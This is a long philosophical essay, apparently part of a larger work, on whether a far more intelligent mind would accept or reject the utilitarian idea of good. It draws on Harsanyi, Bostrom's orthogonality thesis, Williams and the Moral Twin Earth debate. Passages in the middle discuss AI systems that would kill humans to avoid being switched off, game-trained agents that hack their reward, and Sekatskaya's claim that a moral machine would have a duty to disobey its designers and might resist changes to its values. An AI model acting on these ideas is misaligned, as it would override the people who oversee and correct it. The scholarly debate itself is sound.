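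The theorem also doesn't show that the observer cares about anyone. An observer that is indifferent to everything satisfies the assumptions, because it gives everyone's preferences zero weight. So does an observer that wants everyone's preferences frustrated and gives them all negative weight, because it is still indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. We can exclude both by requiring the observer to prefer whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes, but an observer that meets this requirement already cares about everyone.

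A greater mind that had found a good outside well-being also could not accept Pareto indifference. It might value a forest whose existence makes no difference to anyone. An observer can also object to the axioms. A father with one toy and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child, because the toss is fair. This preference breaks the axioms if the outcomes are just who gets the toy, but few people would call him incoherent.

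D'Aspremont and Mongin report that critics have questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. One problem is that the utilities represent preferences between prospects, including risky ones, so they may not measure how well anyone's life is going. Mongin argues that at least one major objection from the economist Amartya Sen can be answered.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that a coherent observer that already respects everyone's preferences must add them up in some weighted way, a conclusion many critics of utilitarianism would like to avoid. A greater mind that accepted Harsanyi's assumptions could not reject aggregation merely because it disliked the implication that enough headaches outweigh a death.

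### The cosmic host

Greater minds might also agree on the weights among themselves. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They could be distant civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, and partly because humans may themselves create a member of it.

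Its members might come to share norms because advanced minds tend to develop similar preferences. They might also coordinate despite starting with different preferences, by dealing with one another directly or by predicting what distant members would do.

Bostrom gives three possible moral grounds for respecting these norms, among them that the norms might be part of what morality consists of, or that they might bind us only as a country's customs bind a visitor.

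The remaining reason to defer to the host matters most to a moral realist. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, members of the host may know them better than we do, as they know nearly everything else better. This argument is similar to the intelligence-gap argument but more careful, because it supports deferring to better judges without assuming what they would conclude. Bostrom concedes that our own moral thinking may be our only way of guessing what the host believes. We therefore can't cite the host as evidence that a greater mind would reject the utilitarian good.

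Bostrom also considers how much say each member should have. The possibilities include one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. Each scheme amounts to a different choice of Harsanyi's weights. One vote per person is close to utilitarian impartiality, while one per joule would give nearly all the weight to whoever controlled the most stars. Bostrom thinks humans shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to them. This is good advice for a newcomer, but a realist can't use it to determine which scheme is right.

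Agreement among advanced minds would count in favour of a shared moral truth if the minds had unrelated origins, had never been in contact and had nothing to gain by agreeing. An agreement reached by bargaining would reflect the minds' relative power more than any moral truth. Minds could also develop similar preferences without any insight. Bostrom mentions the possibility that nearly all artificial minds that fail to share their makers' goals go wrong in the same direction, in which case the universe could be full of minds that agree because they have the same fault.

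If advanced minds agreed about mathematics and physics but still disagreed about ethics after hearing one another's arguments, that would count against the idea. If the norms held only because the strongest member enforced them, humans might be wise to obey them but would have little reason to think them true. Bostrom allows that the host might be deeply divided. Human disagreement is weak evidence of this, since far more advanced societies would live under very different conditions. Nobody can yet observe the minds whose agreement or disagreement would settle the question.

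### What realism leaves open

If moral realism is true, a mind that knew every moral truth would accept the utilitarian idea of good if and only if that idea is correct. Someone who thinks it 60 per cent likely to be correct should therefore think it 60 per cent likely that such a mind would accept it. How much more intelligent that mind is than a cricket doesn't change the figure, unless it gives the person some reason to doubt their own view. The figure doesn't cover whether knowing the moral truth would motivate the mind to act.

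So realism alone doesn't settle whether a better mind would reject the utilitarian idea of good. The moral truth could be utilitarian, as Singer thinks. It could be as alien as the ethics of impartial celibacy that Kahane derives from taking evolutionary debunking seriously. It could also include the utilitarian idea alongside others. Crisp imagines two acts that involve the same injustice and whose only relevant difference is that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier outcome. A greater mind could accept this and also recognise rights, desert or goods that no human has thought of.

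Crisp thinks this modest principle is beyond dispute, but that philosophers should suspend judgement about the larger theories because others equally well placed to judge keep disagreeing with them.

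## Whether knowing what is good would move a mind to pursue it

Suppose that a greater mind learned the whole moral truth, and that the utilitarian idea of good was part of it. The mind might still do nothing to promote well-being. It could explain better than any philosopher has why a child's pain is bad, yet spend its time counting grains of sand. If knowing what is good always moved a mind to pursue it, a well-informed mind's indifference to well-being would be evidence that well-being isn't good. But if a mind can know what is good without being moved to pursue it, that indifference might not be evidence about ethics at all.

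### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something a mind pursues for its own sake. An artificial mind could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the sand on Boracay or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

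Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is easy to believe on this definition, because a woman who is good at reading timetables can use that skill to visit her mother or to rob a train. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

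David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. This view would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an intelligent mind might never acquire those beliefs, or might have a desire strong enough to override them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about paperclip-making superintelligences are highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. That may be true of the machines people are likely to build. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and a claim about *any* sufficiently intelligent observer must also hold for unlikely minds.

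### Could it think again?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence usually mean something that far surpasses humans in virtually every domain, including ethics, and not just in planning. People can step back from what they are doing and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A mind that surpassed us at everything could presumably step back in this way too.

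Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a program can work out that it will not win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never considers that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that something is more important than winning at Go without accepting it. An intelligent mind can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing this. If "more important" means "better for my goal", then nothing is more important than winning for a mind that wants only to win at Go. Häggström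 acknowledges that this reading may seem to assume subjectivism. A realist would say that the program got the answer wrong.

Even if the program correctly worked out what is good, it would have little reason to change its goal, just as a football player has little reason to stop wanting his own team to win. A paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would lead to. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximiser and any paperclips it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser would agree, but only because switching would leave more paperclips than refusing.

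Dung argued in *Analysis* in 2024 that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, and still not care. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and say that moral insight without motivation is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. Their objection is fair, but the paperclip argument is a reasonable defence of that assumption.

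### People who change their minds about what they want

One difficulty is that people do seem to revise their final goals. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it, happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

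Dung has two answers. One is that people's real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers give up food for a cause that doesn't plausibly serve another basic drive, such as the one for oxygen.

Dung's better answer is that artificial minds may differ from humans in this respect. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its score on a measure someone else has chosen. The measure can be almost anything, and getting better at scoring doesn't lead the system to question it. Some programs trained on video games have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the much broader abilities of a superintelligence in this way, whatever the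 measure.

This answer preserves the orthogonality thesis for some artificial minds, which is enough for Dung's argument. It doesn't apply to a giant from Sirius who evolved, as people did, with a jumble of desires he only partly understands. But Häggström suspects people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, and Bostrom suggests something similar. If they are right, a greater mind that knew exactly what it wanted might be harder to persuade than we are.

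### Picking up ethics along the way

A mind might also acquire good goals while becoming intelligent. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts from how infants learn about the world, which is largely by predicting what will happen next. Other people are the most important part of an infant's world. To predict them well, the infant has to represent what they want and believe, not just what she would want in their place. She builds up a picture of social life that isn't centred on herself, much as a foraging animal builds a map that isn't centred on its own position. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful.

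Railton suggests that factual and ethical learning may have a common root. If so, it would be hard to remove a mind's ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. He cites research showing that psychopaths tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, although people often imagine them as supremely rational. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he argues that they succeed by exploiting trust that others have built up, and that a community mostly of such people would be bad at learning together.

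Dung's distinction applies here too, since a torturer also needs an accurate idea of what hurts. Applying it is a little unfair to Railton, who means a capacity to respond appropriately to what matters ethically, not merely to notice it. But much of his argument for expecting that response is that cooperation is advantageous. He thinks superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". This depends on what humans could offer them, since even people, who are unusually good at cooperating, have found no use for crickets except as food, pets and experimental subjects.

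Petersen argues that a mind with a complicated final goal would have to reason its way to ethics. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for anyone to program in advance. The machine would have to learn whether a staple counts, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one that could never hold paper because the machine has used all the paper to make paperclips. It couldn't learn this by appealing to some further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. Petersen proposes that it would adjust its beliefs and its possible goals until they were coherent.

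He thinks coherence also rules out more goals than Bostrom allows. Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense who, like the man in Parfit's example, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday, but she knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel it, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks less like a good planner with an odd preference than like two people in conflict. This is a good point about goals that change during the week, but it doesn't apply to someone who always wants paperclips.

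Petersen's step from coherence to ethics depends on software's ability to copy itself. A mind that can copy itself would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that pursues its goals. It would also see no sharp line between its own goals and those of the people who designed it, so it would ask why they had wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, it would see that her goals had grown out of other people's. In the end it would look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

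This would bring the mind fairly close to the utilitarian good, at least if well-being is getting what one wants. But knowing where its goals came from doesn't oblige a mind to serve the goals of its predecessors. Our distant ancestors included animals with minds no richer than a cricket's, and hardly anyone who learns this feels bound by what those animals wanted. Coherence doesn't require kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He also admits that his argument wouldn't apply to a mind with a simple enough goal, such as making one exactly specified kind of paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

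### From moral truth to moral action

The remaining case for a moral superintelligence combines three claims that Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": that there is an objective moral truth, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn it, and that any such mind that learns it must act on it. If all three were true, the paperclip maximiser would stop making paperclips unless morality required it to make them. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true, but he concedes that his argument is slightly circular. It assumes that a mind can keep a goal like making paperclips however intelligent it becomes, which would be false if the three claims were true.

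*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a looser version. It argues that more intelligent minds tend to have truer beliefs, including truer moral beliefs if there are moral truths. It concludes that superintelligent minds are likely to be moral, because believing that something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. Each step is plausible as a tendency, but the argument is less reliable than any single step because it needs all of them to hold. If each of three independent steps held 80 per cent of the time, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

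The claim about motivation is the hardest to establish, since philosophers are about evenly divided over internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains that internalists think sincere moral judgement is necessarily linked to motivation, while externalists think the link is contingent. Even internalism is weaker than Häggström's third claim requires, since a man may feel some reluctance to steal and steal anyway. As Dung notes, many internalists also hold that the link exists only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a mind that cared only about pentagons might be neither.

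Dung nevertheless grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it makes no difference. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, only that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends. On their view, he uses moral words as someone might explain the rules of a club he doesn't intend to join. Similarly, if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

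This reply seems right, but if the superintelligence makes no moral judgements, it presumably doesn't know the moral truth either. Dung can therefore accept internalism only by denying that enough intelligence guarantees moral knowledge. Bostrom allows for this too when he says that a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. But many realists will find it hard to believe that a mind could know everything else about pain and miss the fact that it is bad.

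A mind that isn't moved to pursue the utilitarian good has not necessarily found anything wrong with it. If externalism is true, the mind may agree with utilitarians and not care. If strong internalism is true, it may have made no moral judgement at all, so humans would have no judgement to defer to.

### Two routes to shared values

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) describes two ways artificial minds might come to share human values without being forced to. One is through objective moral truth. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial could all discover them, just as they could all prove the same theorem. Sekatskaya thinks they would then have a decent chance of agreeing, but wouldn't be certain to. A free agent can recognise a moral law and still break it, which is impossible with a physical law.

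Also, a mind that accepted the moral truth would not necessarily agree with us. If a machine that was a moral agent discovered that its designers had given it the wrong values, it would have a duty to disobey them. This is the sort of correction the intelligence-gap argument predicts, but it would come from a mind that cared about doing right.

The other route is convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits because they face similar problems, as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to acquire a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Intelligent machines might adopt similar rules even if there were no moral truths, provided that they lived among other agents and cooperation remained worthwhile. But such a rule only protects members of the group and doesn't require counting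 everyone's well-being equally. Human societies have generally had such rules without extending them to animals such as crickets.

Sekatskaya then asks why a machine that could rewrite itself would keep its moral sense once that became inconvenient. She compares deleting it to taking a "Psychopathy Pill", after which people would no longer care about babies and might even enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and certain to face no consequences. A machine might likewise refuse to delete its moral sense if its concern for others was really its own. Sekatskaya doubts that a machine would have such concern if humans kept threatening to modify or delete it, so she wants advanced machines to have legal rights.

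A mind that judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has will usually decide against the change. This makes a paperclip maximiser hard to reform, and it also makes a kind mind hard to corrupt, which is why such a mind would refuse the pill. So a mind that began by caring about everyone's well-being could become much more intelligent and still have no motive to stop caring.

### Arguments and the minds that hear them

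In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that for any argument, there is some possible mind that doesn't accept it. The claim covers belief as well as motivation. A machine's program is its mind, so whether the machine accepts an argument depends on how that program works. He thinks people resist this claim because they imagine a reasonable listener inside every machine, who would hear a good enough argument and overrule the program. Removing all of a mind's assumptions wouldn't make it an impartial judge, because it would then be as unable to reason as a rock.

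Even minds that follow the same rules of inference can disagree. Suppose two of them see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One mind starts with ordinary assumptions about barrels and concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red. The other starts with different assumptions, applies the same theorem of probability correctly, and gets 2/7. The second mind's assumptions may be less reasonable, but it won't discover that by applying the theorem more carefully.

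There could still be moral truth, because Yudkowsky concludes only that what makes an argument valid can't be its power to persuade every possible mind.

So his claim counts equally against the view that any sufficiently intelligent observer would accept the utilitarian good and the view that any would reject it. The orthogonality thesis gives a more direct counterexample to the second view. If more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, then some possible, arbitrarily intelligent mind has the final goal of maximising everyone's well-being, summed impartially. Such a mind might conceivably think utilitarianism false and pursue it regardless. But if a mind can pursue a goal while rejecting the moral theory behind it, we couldn't infer that another mind thought utilitarianism false from its goal of making paperclips.

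If a defender restricts the claim to minds that reason well, its truth depends on where good reasoning leads. Häggström pictures a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that these paths can end almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests that they all end in the same place. There may also be a limited number of endpoints, and where a mind starts determines which one it reaches. If there is only one endpoint, either all these minds will end up pursuing the utilitarian good or none will, and their intelligence doesn't tell us which. If there are several, "any would reject" is true only if none of them is the utilitarian good, and "any would accept" is true only if all of them are versions of it.

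## The view that values depend on the valuer and are many

If well-informed minds can reason well and still end up with different final goals, there may be no further fact about which goals are right. People who think that values depend on the valuer believe there is no such fact. In their view, a far more intelligent mind that cared nothing for well-being would have no more standing to correct humans than humans would have to correct it.

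People who think values depend on the valuer often add that there are many values, which is a separate claim. If a man still cares only about pleasure after all the reflection he can manage, he has only one basic value, even though it depends entirely on him. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), by contrast, held that there are many basic values and that nobody can create or abolish them by wanting to.

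### Berlin's many values

Berlin thought that great goods conflict with one another. He liked to point out that if the wolves have complete liberty, the lambs die, so a society that wants both liberty and equality has to give up some of each. He took another example from Machiavelli. The courage and public spirit of the Roman republic are admirable, and so are the humility and forgiveness of a Christian saint, but nobody can fully have both. Berlin concluded that a life containing every good in full is impossible in principle.

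Berlin denied that this made values a matter of taste. If one person prefers coffee and another champagne, they have nothing to argue about. But a modern reader can understand why a Roman admired courage, imagine living as he did, and see what she would gain and lose. Berlin called such values objective partly because people can recognise them even in societies whose way of life they reject. He also thought there were limits to what anyone could intelligibly value. He imagined a man who sticks pins into people and sees no difference between that and sticking them into a tennis ball. Berlin would have thought this man was mad, rather than someone with a different scheme of values.

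So Berlin's values don't depend on what any one person or culture wants, but they do depend on a range of concerns that humans share, and a giant from Sirius might not share those concerns. The philosopher W. D. Ross, a pluralist who was also a realist, thought that virtue, knowledge and pleasure were each good in themselves, whatever anyone wanted. If values are many in the way Ross thought, a greater mind could still correct us about them, so the opposing view has to rest on values being subjective.

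Plurality is a separate threat to the utilitarian good. Berlin doubted that values such as liberty and equality can be measured on a common scale. A utilitarian can reply that liberty matters only as part of people's well-being, but then she has to combine it with the other parts to get one number for each person. If there is no common scale, she can't do this, and she has no numbers to add up across people. Humans have already raised this objection, so finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

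### No cosmic test

The best-known case against judging human values from outside is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams noticed that Renaissance writers who celebrated the dignity of man and Martin Luther, who thought man was wretchedly fallen, both assumed that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. People who feel crushed by the size of the universe assume this too, but they think the importance is tiny. Bertrand Russell wrote mournfully about the subject, but the philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

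Williams thought that Russell had confused failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities can't be unimportant from it. They are important from the human point of view, and people who act on this need only think that humans matter more to them, not that humans matter more absolutely.

The intelligence-gap argument can lead to the same confusion. A greater mind might find human concerns small, as people find a cricket's concerns small. That would be a fact about how human concerns looked to that mind, and showing that they really were small would take another argument.

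However, a realist doesn't need the universe to have a point of view. Seven is prime regardless of anyone's point of view, and pain might be bad in the same way. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes a similar objection from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks that people can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that Williams had argued elsewhere against reasons that apply to people whatever they care about. He did, but much of *The Human Prejudice* then depends on that other argument, and readers who think pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it can reject both.

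### "It's a human being"

When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking what the victims are like. Singer calls this kind of preference for humans speciesism and compares it to racism. He thinks killing a person is especially serious because of certain mental abilities, such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should check whether each individual has them.

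Williams asked why those powers should count when being human doesn't. People esteem rationality, but they care about humanity as well. If the answer is that a universe with rational beings in it is better, it relies on the cosmic scale of value again. He also thought the preference for humans works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually give a further reason, and seem not to need one.

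Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could stop making excuses and simply say "he's one of us". Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked and admitted that the difference didn't prove the human preference innocent. That is a fair defense of Williams, but the candid racist is still a problem for anyone who thinks "one of us" is reason enough. Williams's better answer is that the people racists exclude can argue back. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced, whereas the only question about cows is how humans should treat them. A greater mind could also argue back, so this answer doesn't excuse humans for ignoring one.

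Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. Suppose we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks it shows only that chemistry doesn't matter to us. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics, and the silicon people would count as human in that sense because they had always lived among us. If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity might extend to quite a strange mind, provided it shared enough of human life.

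One of the best examples comes from the philosopher Cora Diamond, a defender of Williams, who pointed out in 1978 that people don't eat their dead. The dead aren't rational and can't suffer, yet people would refuse to eat them even if the meat were wholesome and the death an accident. A utilitarian can point to the relatives' feelings, but the relatives would be upset *because* they think it a terrible thing to do to a human being. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, asks whether such practices are evidence against the theory or are themselves called into question by it. A more intelligent observer could ask this too, but would have no obvious way of answering it for us.

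### Taking on all the suffering in the world

Utilitarians sometimes correct for human bias by imagining a benevolent version of Firth's ideal observer, who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. One of Williams's objections was that this observer would also count the suffering animals inflict on one another, so people who took guidance from him would have to police nature, which Williams thought was crazy. McMahan accepts something close to this conclusion and has written that we have reason to want carnivorous species to die out.

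Williams's other objection was that nobody who uses the model has thought about what the observer would go through. Feeling every pain in the world as vividly as one's own would be unbearable, even for a few seconds. He thought that anyone who acted on such an experience would destroy the planet if they could.

Singer and Savulescu object that this observer counts only suffering. Utilitarians count happiness too, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect the total to favour annihilation. Grau doubts that Williams made such a simple mistake. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Someone who truly took on the world's suffering might not be consoled by its pleasures.

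This may well be how a person would respond, but it is weak evidence about a greater mind. Fainting at the sight of every wound would not make a doctor a better judge of which patient to treat first. A far greater mind might be able to attend to every pain on Earth without being overwhelmed. Williams could answer that a mind which stayed calm would not be taking on the suffering as the sufferers feel it. He may be right, but the mind could still know how bad each pain was for whoever had it, which is all the utilitarian formula requires.

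### Aliens who mean well

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space. He thought stories about hostile aliens were too easy, because people would defend themselves, so he described two other kinds. The first are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they would like to live very close to us. The second are fairly good-looking and entirely reasonable. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and have learned that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture.

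Humans would probably split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might resist absorption by a larger one. Williams thought people already have this idea of loyalty but rarely need to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species. The collaborators would appeal to principles they share with the aliens. But the aliens might conclude from these principles that humans can't be reformed and that things will go better without them. Williams didn't see how the collaborators could be sure that their reluctance to agree wasn't just another prejudice.

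Singer, as Grau quotes him, replies that people should be on the side that does what is right. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge would find no alternative to removing humanity, but if one did, he says we should reject our tribal instincts and accept that judgment. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify fighting back even if morality didn't. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal *morality* could justify resistance.

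Singer's answer is at least consistent, though a subjectivist will deny that either side is right independently of what anyone cares about. But loyalty doesn't show that the aliens are wrong about what is good. A father may knowingly save his drowning daughter instead of two strangers without thinking that the outcome is better. A resister could also accept the aliens' ranking of outcomes and fight them anyway. Williams's story is mainly about what people should do, which the utilitarian idea of good leaves open. The story also doesn't settle which loyalties are acceptable, a question raised in the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. Williams mentions the lies and violence that often accompany loyalty to a group.

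### What people want and what they would want

The opposing view's positive account of value comes in two kinds. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, as Forethought sets it out, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. If everyone else adopted your preferences, you would say they had converged on the truth, but they would say the same of you if you adopted theirs. Most people care much more about avoiding starvation themselves than about a stranger avoiding it, so they can't all get what they want by adopting one another's preferences.

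The simple version also can't easily allow for mistakes. In one of Bernard Williams's examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he has taken for gin. He prefers to drink the mixture, so on the simple version drinking it is better. Idealised subjectivism avoids this by basing what is better on what he would prefer if he knew the facts and had thought the matter through. A greater mind could then help him, for example by telling him that the gin is petrol.

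It is hard to know how much reflection idealised subjectivism should require. It needs enough to rule out the petrol, but it becomes less convincing as the reflection goes further. Forethought describes someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might no longer see any reason to give a partner's interests special weight, and might want to spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. They are making a mistake if what is good is whatever they would want after all that reflection, but they might reasonably answer that the being at the end of the process is a stranger whose wishes don't bind them.

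### Two hedonists

In Forethought's essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use these distinctions to argue that people probably won't all come to agree on the right moral view and act on it, whether or not moral realism is true.

If realism is true, the moral truth need not match what people already want, and may strike them as very strange. They might learn it and not care, or, if moral beliefs motivate people, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. This makes it more likely that a greater mind's ethics would look alien to us, but an alien ethics could still be utilitarian, since many people already find it alien to be told that a trolley should hit a human stranger rather than two ants.

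Forethought argues that if realism is false, there are too many free parameters, meaning questions that neither facts nor consistency can settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so think only pleasure is good, could still disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had, and about what sort of brain produces them most efficiently. One might want to fill the galaxy with calm contentment and the other with brief ecstasies, and each would think the other was wasting nearly all of it.

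They can't settle this by looking more closely at pleasure. A note in Forethought's *Better Futures* quotes Derek Parfit's observation that satisfying a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Pleasure is also hard to measure by how strongly an experience attracts whoever has it, because people value hard exercise and sad films, which are partly unpleasant, and addicts can crave a drug they no longer think does them any good.

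People must also decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions, how much simplicity counts in favour of a theory, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Forethought gives a mathematical version of its comparison with walkers, which treats reflection as a random walk on a plane. The average distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing draws their views together, which is the point in dispute. A realist would expect the truth to draw them together, and someone who thinks that good experiences reveal their own value to whoever has them would also expect views to converge.

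This is a strong argument against the near-perfect agreement that Moorhouse and MacAskill think a nearly ideal future would require, but a much weaker one against the utilitarian good. Both hedonists accept all three parts of the utilitarian good and disagree only about what the *w*'s measure. A greater mind that disagreed with us in the same way would also be a hedonist and accept all three parts.

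The argument also poses a problem for some who hold the opposing view, who tend to assume that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection and that only aliens or machines would differ. Forethought considers this less plausible than it looks, because shared human preferences are not specific enough to lead all humans to the same values. If free parameters make the greater mind's values differ from ours, they probably also make humans' values differ from one another.

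Disagreement after reflection would not prove subjectivism, however. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a forum post, points out that a realist and an antirealist can agree on whether people will converge and still dispute whether there is a moral truth. Some followers of Kant expect all reasoners to agree but do not believe in an independent moral truth, while some realists believe in one but think most minds will never find it.

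### Whether the greater mind means the same by "good"

If the greater mind said, in English, that well-being is not what is good, it would contradict utilitarians only if it meant the same thing by "good" as they do. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, that bears on this.

The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment is adapted from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. When the people there call it "water", their word refers to XYZ, so they don't disagree with us about what water is. Some moral realists think moral words get their meaning in a similar way. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple version of their theory, on which "right" refers to whatever natural property of actions governs people's praise and blame.

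Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes two communities that pose a problem for this theory. People on Earth call an option good if it maximises happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call it good if they could will it as a universal law. Both resent anyone who goes against their standard. According to the theory, "good" refers to a different property in each community. If an Earthling calls a kind lie good and a Twin Earthling denies it, both may be right, and they aren't disagreeing any more than people who use "water" for different liquids.

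If two communities both use a moral word to decide what to do, and would argue if they met, hardly anyone believes that they merely mean different things by it. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call a theory of meaning "chauvinistic" if it ties a word so tightly to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear. Their target was a kind of realism, but simple subjectivism has the same fault. If "good" just means "what I prefer", two people arguing about euthanasia don't contradict each other, just as two people in different countries don't when one says "the president is a crook" and the other says "the president is not a crook", each about their own president. Defenders of the view that values depend on the valuer therefore do better to say that a human and a more intelligent observer disagree in attitude.

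In a realist reply, *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) agrees that moral words work somewhat like "water", but argues that we look to ethical theory, not science, to find out what they refer to. Two groups mean the same by "good" if the same *moral* kind of thing guides their use of the word, even if they apply it to things that have little else in common. People with wildly different moral views can then disagree. But if only pentagons had ever guided a mind's use of "good", Sayre-McCord's account would probably imply that the mind meant something else by it. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several philosophers advise realists to accept that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings don't disagree, whatever our intuitions.

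Utilitarians would gain very little if the greater mind were merely talking about something other than good, even though nothing it said could then refute them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines someone who knows both our norms and the twins' norms, as a visitor to Moral Twin Earth might. That person knows what is good and what is twin-good, and still has to decide which to be guided by. People who heard the greater mind's verdict would be in the same position, and no theory of what words mean would settle what they should do.

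### Progress without moral facts

A subjectivist still has to explain why abolishing slavery was an improvement, and can say that people came to meet their own standards better. In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. He could appeal to the principles of liberty that his listeners had just been celebrating and show that their country violated them by allowing people to be sold. Recognizing that violation doesn't require any moral facts beyond human attitudes.

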